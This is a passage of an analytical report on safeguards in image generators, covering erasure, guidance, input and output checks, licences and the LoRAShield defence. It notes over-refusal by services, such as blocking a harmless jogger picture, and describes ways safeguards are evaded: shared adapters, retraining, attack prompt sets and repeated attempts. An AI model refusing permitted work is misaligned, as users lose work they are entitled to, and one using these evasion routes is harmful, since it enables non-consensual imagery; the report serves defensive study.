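The effort required still matters in other cases. Almost half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and extra work might well put off people with so little commitment. There may also be no ready-made adapter for a person who isn't famous, so anyone who wants to abuse their likeness has to make one. That obstacle is shrinking, because newer generators can copy someone's appearance from an uploaded picture without further training. Developers of such generators have to test them with photographs as well as text.

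These counts don't measure how often people bypass safeguards. Teaching a model a new face doesn't necessarily restore anything a developer removed, and Hawkins and colleagues didn't record which of the original models had safeguards. They also generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they relied on what uploaders wrote. About 15% of the 34,439 models had the tag "sexy" and under 1% had more explicit tags. But uploaders have a reason to hide a sexual purpose, because the site forbids sexual depictions of real people. The counts also miss models that people kept private.

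On the other site, models whose names advertised sexual content made up about 4% of the variants in the same study's sample and about 10% of monthly downloads. Much of that content may be lawful. The downloads show a steady demand for adapted models that produce what many developers try to suppress.

The sites' own rules may matter as much as the safeguards in the weights. The second site forbids publishing content without the consent of the people shown, and about 4% of the variants examined there depicted real people, compared with 18% on the first site. The comparison is rough because the sites attract different users and the sample from the first site contained only adapters. But a site can remove a shared adapter, which the developer of the original model can't do.

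### When another copy is already public

Most published erasures, including all those on Stable Diffusion 1.4, do not stop someone who can download the original model from generating the erased concept. They can still protect users who don't want the original, such as a school that chooses the erased version for its pupils.

If the base model stays private, the danger a first release adds, often called its marginal risk, depends on what people can already do with other public models. Black Forest Labs made this comparison for its FLUX.2 models by hiring a testing firm, Cinder, to run the same tests on them and on other companies' models. It reports that the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities.

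A better model can do more harm each time it fails, so a lower failure rate isn't enough to make a safeguard defensible. Black Forest Labs describes its Flux models as leading the most capable open-weight generators. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of models depicting real people jumped in the month when a more capable family of released models appeared, even though older ones were still available. The timing doesn't prove causation, but it suggests that people move to a better model even when they already have one that works. The availability of an old unprotected model is therefore a weak justification for releasing a much better one without protection.

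The choice of baseline is also a problem. If each developer only has to be safer than the worst public model, one careless release lowers the standard for every later release. Comparing a new model with the safest public model of similar quality would avoid this.

The same reasoning limits the case for withholding weights. Keeping a model private does little to prevent harm if the public can download another that does the same thing equally well, and outsiders still lose the chance to study the private one. Withholding is most valuable when a model can do something harmful that no public model can.

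### What developers state about their own releases

Stability AI describes its practice in a transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025. Tencent's main statements are in the model card *HunyuanImage-3.0* (2025) and its licence. The table compares these statements with those of Black Forest Labs.

| | Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2-dev | Stability AI, image models | Tencent, HunyuanImage 3.0 |
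|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Nudity, pornography and known child sexual abuse material | Sexual and other unsafe images | No safety filtering described in the model card |
| Safety tuning | Several rounds of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" | None described in the model card |
| Must users filter the output? | Yes, or review it before sharing | No such duty among its stated commitments | No |
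| Test after further training | None; the company says its evaluation couldn't measure this | None mentioned in the report's summary | None described in the model card |

None of the three describes a test of its safeguards after further training, although the research suggests that safeguards in the weights are weakest then. Black Forest Labs at least acknowledges this. It expects that removing its safeguards will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That may be true, but later tests have contradicted similar expectations among developers of erasure methods. The company could check by letting outsiders fine-tune the model on ordinary pictures and on a lawful stand-in for the prohibited content.

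Its tests of evasion are much stronger. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including disguised requests and requests to undress someone in an uploaded photograph, and people judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its safety tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. But it commissioned the tests itself, and the text of its report gives no absolute failure rates. Without those, readers can't tell how often the released models still fail, since a 90% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

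Stability AI reports that it stress-tested all of its generative models for child sexual abuse material and found no problems. It used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as indicators. For Stable Diffusion 3, it also worked with a British law enforcement unit, which couldn't get the model to produce such material. The summary omits the number of prompts, so it is hard to tell how thorough the tests were. It also doesn't specify whether the company merges its safety LoRAs into the weights, which determines whether users can leave them out.

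Stability AI also promises, in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data. Creţu and colleagues tested this kind of separation and found that it gave released models no protection.

Tencent's model card for HunyuanImage 3.0 covers installation and picture quality but has no section on safety, though the company may describe safety work elsewhere. The model was the most vulnerable one tested in Black Forest Labs' comparison, but Black Forest Labs is a competitor. Tencent's licence (2025) forbids users from circumventing the company's safeguards but doesn't require them to run filters. It also excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which limits who has permission to use the model but can't stop anyone from downloading it.

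Another Chinese company, Alibaba, released its Qwen-Image model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image*). That licence places no limits on what people generate. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists filtering among the steps in preparing the training data, but presents those steps as a way to improve how the model draws text.

The filter duty in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* goes further than any of the other terms. Users must either run content filters or review their pictures for unlawful or infringing content before sharing them, and these restrictions also apply to adapted versions. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require businesses to do one or the other as well. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they comply.

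This gives Black Forest Labs grounds to act against a business that drops its filters. It is much less effective against an anonymous person at home, who arguably has nothing to review if they choose review over filters and never share a picture.

The filter duty also doesn't cover the two smallest FLUX.2 models, which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's page for one of them, *flux.2-klein-4b*, advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, but this advice isn't binding. Black Forest Labs' defence is that the small models did best in its tests, which makes it especially important to know what happens after users retrain them.

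### What lawful users lose

Black Forest Labs aims its safeguards at non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but it filters nudity much more broadly. Its reason is that a model can combine lawful elements into an unlawful picture. That reason is sound, but the broader filtering also makes the model less useful to life-drawing teachers, anatomists and anyone illustrating a leaflet about breast cancer.

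The developers' statements don't show how much these users lose. Black Forest Labs reports a general performance rating alongside its safety results, but that rating could stay high even if the model drew bodies badly. ESD's damage to related harmless concepts showed that the losses can be large. A developer could measure them directly by asking doctors and artists to judge a set of lawful pictures.

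The licence's required filters only have to stop unlawful or infringing content, so lawful nudes are allowed. But the licence also says users may not "enable functionality disabled by FLUX Model". An illustrator who retrained the model to draw the body accurately might breach that term even if every picture was lawful.

An overly broad safeguard could also lead users to remove it. If a painter can't get an ordinary nude from the released model, the easiest remedy is an adapter that someone else has shared, which may restore far more than the painter wanted. The demand for sexual variants makes this plausible, but no study has tested whether narrower safeguards would reduce that demand.

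Adjustable guidance suits these users best because they can turn it down. How broad a weight-based safeguard should be depends on what the model does. Broad suppression of nudity is easier to defend in a model that edits photographs of real people than in one meant for painting and illustration, especially if the illustration model can't take a photograph as input. When the safeguard fails in a model that edits photographs of real people, there is an identifiable victim.

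### What an accurate safety claim would say

Nobody can check a claim that a model is "safe for release", so a developer could instead publish a more specific statement, such as this one with invented figures: "In 4,000 attempts by outside testers, this version produced the prohibited content 80 times. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, it did so 200 times. People who train it on the prohibited content can restore it." The statement should also identify the exact file tested, since results from another version may not apply. Users also need to know whether an unprotected version is public and which lawful subjects the model now draws badly.

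A developer can defend this modest claim. It supports filtering the training data and suppressing any unwanted content that remains before the first release, because these steps protect ordinary users and people who receive adapted copies, and make deliberate misuse somewhat harder. It doesn't support a release that would be acceptable only if nobody could restore the content. No safeguard tested so far prevents this, so a developer who needs that guarantee has to keep the weights private.

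## Which safeguard is defensible in a hosted service?

Safety guidance is much easier to defend in a hosted service than in a released model, because users can't switch it off unless the service offers that setting. They can still try to evade guidance or erasure with unusual prompts and uploaded pictures, but the provider can check the image model's inputs and outputs to catch some of what the safeguard misses.

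### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the service to undress her. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the later version 2.5 describe a safety model that checks all text and images before generation starts and assesses the intent behind the request. It has a good chance of blocking this request because it checks the photograph and the instruction together. An input check is weaker when the request looks innocent, as with the country prompts that produced so much nudity in Stable Diffusion.

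Guidance or an erased model can help with those prompts because it acts on what the model is drawing. Neither can detect whether the person in a photograph has consented. An uploaded picture may also supply part of the erased concept. In tests by Lu and colleagues, every erased model could complete a partly masked picture of its erased concept. Some services may not be able to use the guidance methods described earlier. Those methods steer noise predictions, but OpenAI's models before GPT Image 2 start by producing image tokens, according to the company's *Image generation* guide.

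An output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch harmful images however the user evaded the other safeguards. OpenAI uses the same safety model to check both inputs and outputs. An output check misses whatever its classifier misses, such as the painterly nudity that NudeNet often fails to detect. It also works less well when the harm depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether a realistic face belongs to a real person.

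Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across requests. One blocked prompt may be a misunderstanding, but twenty similar ones from the same account probably aren't. The *Moderation* guide suggests that businesses use results from OpenAI's classifier to filter content, send requests for review or act against accounts. Monitoring does little to stop someone who succeeds at the first attempt or spreads attempts over many accounts.

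### How often the checks fail

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator that could transform uploaded pictures. The addendum reported how well the safeguards worked in one set of safety tests, with and without refusals by the chat model that passes requests to the generator.

| | Avoided unsafe results | Avoided unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output blocking | 0.969 | 0.899 |
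| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 0.975 | 0.830 |

If these scores are shares of test cases, the extra layer cut unsafe results from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised unnecessary refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. That is a poor trade-off for a greeting-card service, though it may be worthwhile for the most serious content.

With a failure rate of 3.1%, someone who tries 25 times has a 54% chance of getting past the safeguard at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the provider closed the account after five blocked requests, that chance would fall to 15%. The person could open another account, so identity checks matter too. OpenAI says that organisations may have to verify themselves before using its GPT Image models through its API.

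These figures are from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. OpenAI reports in its 2026 system cards that it retrained the safety model in response to feedback and improved its monitoring. The 2025 scores therefore illustrate the trade-off but may not describe the current service accurately.

### Guidance or erasure inside the service

Choi and colleagues compared both kinds of safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using six sets of prompts that other researchers had written to get nudity past safeguards. The table gives the unweighted average of the six success rates. The last column measures how far each method's pictures for ordinary captions differ from the base model's, so lower is better.

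| | Attack prompts that produced nudity | Change to ordinary pictures (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 87% | – |
| SLD, medium | 89% | 57.1 |
| SLD, maximum | 74% | 62.6 |
| Negative prompt | 26% | 51.7 |
| UCE | 20% | 63.3 |
| MACE | 15% | 67.5 |
| ESD | 13% | 53.4 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 5% | 36.1 |

Among the older methods, erasure withstood these prompts better than guidance did. Concept Removal Guidance, the researchers' own method, withstood them better than the erased models did and changed ordinary pictures less. This supports using guidance in a hosted service, but only if the provider chooses a good method, because SLD's medium setting gave no protection against these prompts.

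The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Choi and colleagues chose its list of unwanted terms by checking which ones matched pictures from two of the attack sets they later used for testing. When a chatbot supplied the terms instead, the attacks' success rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on one set and from 16.4% to 27.1% on the other. ESD's rates were 15.2% and 24.2%, so the new method's advantage depends partly on the terms and the attack. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the method may still defeat it, and they recommend it as one safeguard among several.

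The two approaches also need different amounts of computation while the service runs. A negative prompt adds no time, but Concept Removal Guidance raised the time per picture from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and to 6.4 seconds when it suppressed nudity and violence separately. On Stable Diffusion 3, the increase for one concept was about 35%. Erasure that changes existing weights needs computation once, before the service starts using the model.

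*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESD's training takes about 6,100 seconds. Concept Removal Guidance adds 1.6 seconds per picture, so it would use more time than that training after about 3,800 pictures. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different studies, but a busy service would pass that number quickly. Erasure therefore takes less computing time when the provider wants to suppress a concept in every picture.

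Guidance is faster to update than concept erasure. If users discover a new way to request unwanted content, the provider can edit the text that guidance steers away from and use the new version on the next request. ESD needs more than an hour and a half of training for the same change. UCE needs about seven minutes by Chen and colleagues' measurement, although its developers report less than one minute. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a careful provider would test either change before using it.

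Guidance also makes it easier to serve customers with different needs. A school and a medical publisher can use the same weights with different safety settings. If a provider used erasure and let customers choose which of five concepts to erase, it would need up to 32 versions of the weights. Erasure adapters could reduce the storage, and customers of a hosted service couldn't remove them because the provider decides which files to load. However, the provider would still have to test the combinations.

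A provider can sensibly erase concepts that no customer may generate and use guidance for restrictions that vary between customers. The provider needs to test the two together, since guidance that relies on written terms can stop working on a model after concept erasure. The provider also still needs checks on inputs and outputs, which can be updated without changing the image model.

### Settings that customers can loosen

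Services already let business customers adjust some safeguards. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes the controls for Imagen, Google's image generator, as of May 2026. The table compares these controls with those in OpenAI's guide as of September.

| | OpenAI, GPT Image | Google Cloud, Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter strength | Standard by default, or less restrictive | Three levels, with the middle one as default |
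| Effect of the loosest listed level | Filtering continues, but is less strict | Fewer blocked requests, possibly more objectionable content |
| Pictures of people | No separate control in the moderation settings | No people, adults only, or all ages |
| Information about a block | Usually the stage, sometimes broad categories | A reason code, and optional scores for unblocked content |

These controls adjust filters and don't show whether either company uses guidance or erasure inside its model. OpenAI still filters all prompts and generated pictures at the looser setting. Google Cloud lists no "off" level for Imagen on that page, but the reference for Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, lists a level called "BlockNone". It's unclear from that entry alone which customers can use the level or which other protections remain.

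Google Cloud lists filter strength and the generation of minors as separate settings. Imagen 4 allows people of all ages by default. A cautious provider would link the two settings, so that a customer who wants looser sexual-content filtering can't also generate minors. It would also keep the customer's own users from changing these settings.

Detailed error messages create a similar trade-off. Developers need to know why a service blocked a harmless request, but someone trying to evade the filter can use the same information. OpenAI withholds its classifier's internal labels and scores, and advises developers to show users only a general message. Google Cloud can return rounded scores in categories such as violence and pornography for content it didn't block. A customer could use these scores to set its own stricter limits, as long as it doesn't show them to users.

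Customers also complain that the looser settings still block too much. In the forum thread *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a user reports that Google's service drew a dog walking in a park but refused to add an adult man in a jogging suit. According to the error message, generating people required special permission, so the cause was an access restriction. TKR_Josh, in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, reports refusals from another Google model with every adjustable filter off. In *API Issue*, a developer says that GPT Image 2 at its looser setting refused requests that ChatGPT accepted. These complaints are unverified and don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that some services have restrictions customers can't remove. Such restrictions are useful for safety but frustrating when a refusal is wrong.

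Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* tells developers to test their models even though the service has built-in filters. This is reasonable because a business knows its users better than Google does. But a provider that offers a looser setting should also test that setting itself, since good results at the default are weak evidence of how the looser setting performs.

### When customers bring training data or adapters

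A service that lets customers fine-tune its model has some of the same problems as released weights. The provider can inspect the training pictures, but Alam and colleagues found that harmless pictures can also weaken an erasure, so the provider has to repeat its safety tests on each customer's version. Guidance stays in the sampling loop, although the training may change the predictions it uses. An output check can run as before because it examines only the generated picture.

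Uploaded adapters are harder to inspect because the provider may receive the weights without the images used to train them. The provider can test an adapter on a fixed set of prompts, but this won't reveal everything the adapter can do. If customers can download the fine-tuned model, the provider loses control of the sampling loop and its other checks.

Civitai hosts other people's models and also runs them for visitors. It claims to prevent sexual and other unsafe content, but Chen and colleagues used its online generator to make examples of misuse with adapters that depict two politicians. They don't report how many attempts they made, so the trial shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often. It also shows that an adapter can be misused even if the person who uploaded it had a harmless purpose.

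### LoRAShield as a defence for shared adapters

Chen and colleagues' LoRAShield edits an adapter before the platform shares it. In their scenario, someone trains an adapter on private portraits or artwork and asks the platform to block certain uses, such as nude pictures. The attacker can download the edited adapter and control the whole generation process, but doesn't have the original adapter. Neither the attacker nor the platform has the training pictures.

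Let W be one of the base model's cross-attention matrices, D the change that the original adapter makes to it, and D′ the edited change. LoRAShield looks for a D′ that makes this sum small:

‖(W + αD′) · u − (W + αD) · h‖² + b · ‖D′ − D‖²

Here u is the embedding of the unwanted text, h is the embedding of a harmless alternative, and α is the strength at which the user loads the adapter. The first part makes the unwanted text give the same result as the harmless alternative. The second part, weighted by b, keeps the edited adapter close to the original.

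Suppose the base model responds to the unwanted text with a value of 5, the original adapter adds 1 at full strength, and the harmless text gives 2. The edited adapter then has to add −3 instead of 1 to bring the total to 2, so it corrects the base model's response as well as its own. Leaving the adapter out removes this correction, but also the portrait or style that made the adapter useful. Loading it at a lower strength weakens both.

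LoRAShield also trains against small changes to the weights and uses a language model to supply synonyms and opposites. On ordinary prompts, the basic edit had already reduced the nudity score to 0.02, and these additions made little difference.

Chen and colleagues tested two style adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two of its variants. After the edit, nudity scores measured with NudeNet fell from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. They also stayed much lower than the original adapter's on four collections of risky or adversarial prompts. For harmless prompts, the edit usually changed pictures less than choosing new random noise did, although it changed a cat adapter's pictures slightly more, as measured by FID.

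LoRAShield's main results don't measure how well it prevents nude pictures of a real person, which is its most important use. In the tests on the two portrait adapters, of the cat and a politician, it erased "bloody" instead of "nude". The paper also describes a case study with a celebrity adapter but gives no failure rate.

The test of combined adapters is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers loaded the edited adapter together with each of five others, and the nudity score never exceeded 0.08. But four of the five also reduced the original, unedited adapter's score, from 0.63 to 0.22 or less. Only the fifth combination was a demanding test, because the original adapter still scored 0.70 there. LoRAShield lowered that score to 0.08.

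Chen and colleagues didn't test further training. They argue that fine-tuning an edited adapter on harmful pictures would damage its legitimate function, but the results for other erasures make this a risky assumption. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a new adapter on pictures made with the protected one. Their stated goal is to make casual and large-scale misuse harder. Their results support this better than the abstract's broader claim of "secure" sharing.

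Each edit took about 14 seconds, so one processor could edit 100,000 existing adapters in about 16 days, which is practical for a large platform. A platform could also edit every upload without waiting for a request, which matters because someone who uploads an adapter for abuse won't ask for protection. If the platform runs adapters without offering downloads, it can combine the edit with input and output checks and prevent users from altering the file.

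### What a hosted provider can verify

The provider of a hosted service can record which model version, safety settings and checks it used for each request. This lets it confirm that safety guidance was on, compare failures between customers and find out whether a looser setting causes more harm. The publisher of an open-weight model can test it before release but normally can't see how people change or use it afterwards.

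After someone reports an evasion, the provider can also verify the repair by testing the same request and similar ones on the corrected service before applying the correction to everyone. This makes it easier to meet legal duties to correct reported misuse. The repair has to cover older models too, since OpenAI's guide still gives prices for several earlier versions. A shared output check can protect all of them at once, unlike a new erasure, which protects only the version that contains it.

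Records of blocked requests don't include the harmful pictures that every check missed. To estimate how many were missed, the provider needs user reports, deliberate attacks by testers, and human review of a sample of the pictures it allowed. Storing prompts and private photographs for this purpose creates a privacy risk, so the provider has to limit who can see them and how long it keeps them. Outsiders can usually test only through the prompt box, so a provider that wants others to trust its reported failure rate should let independent testers examine the records and safeguards directly.
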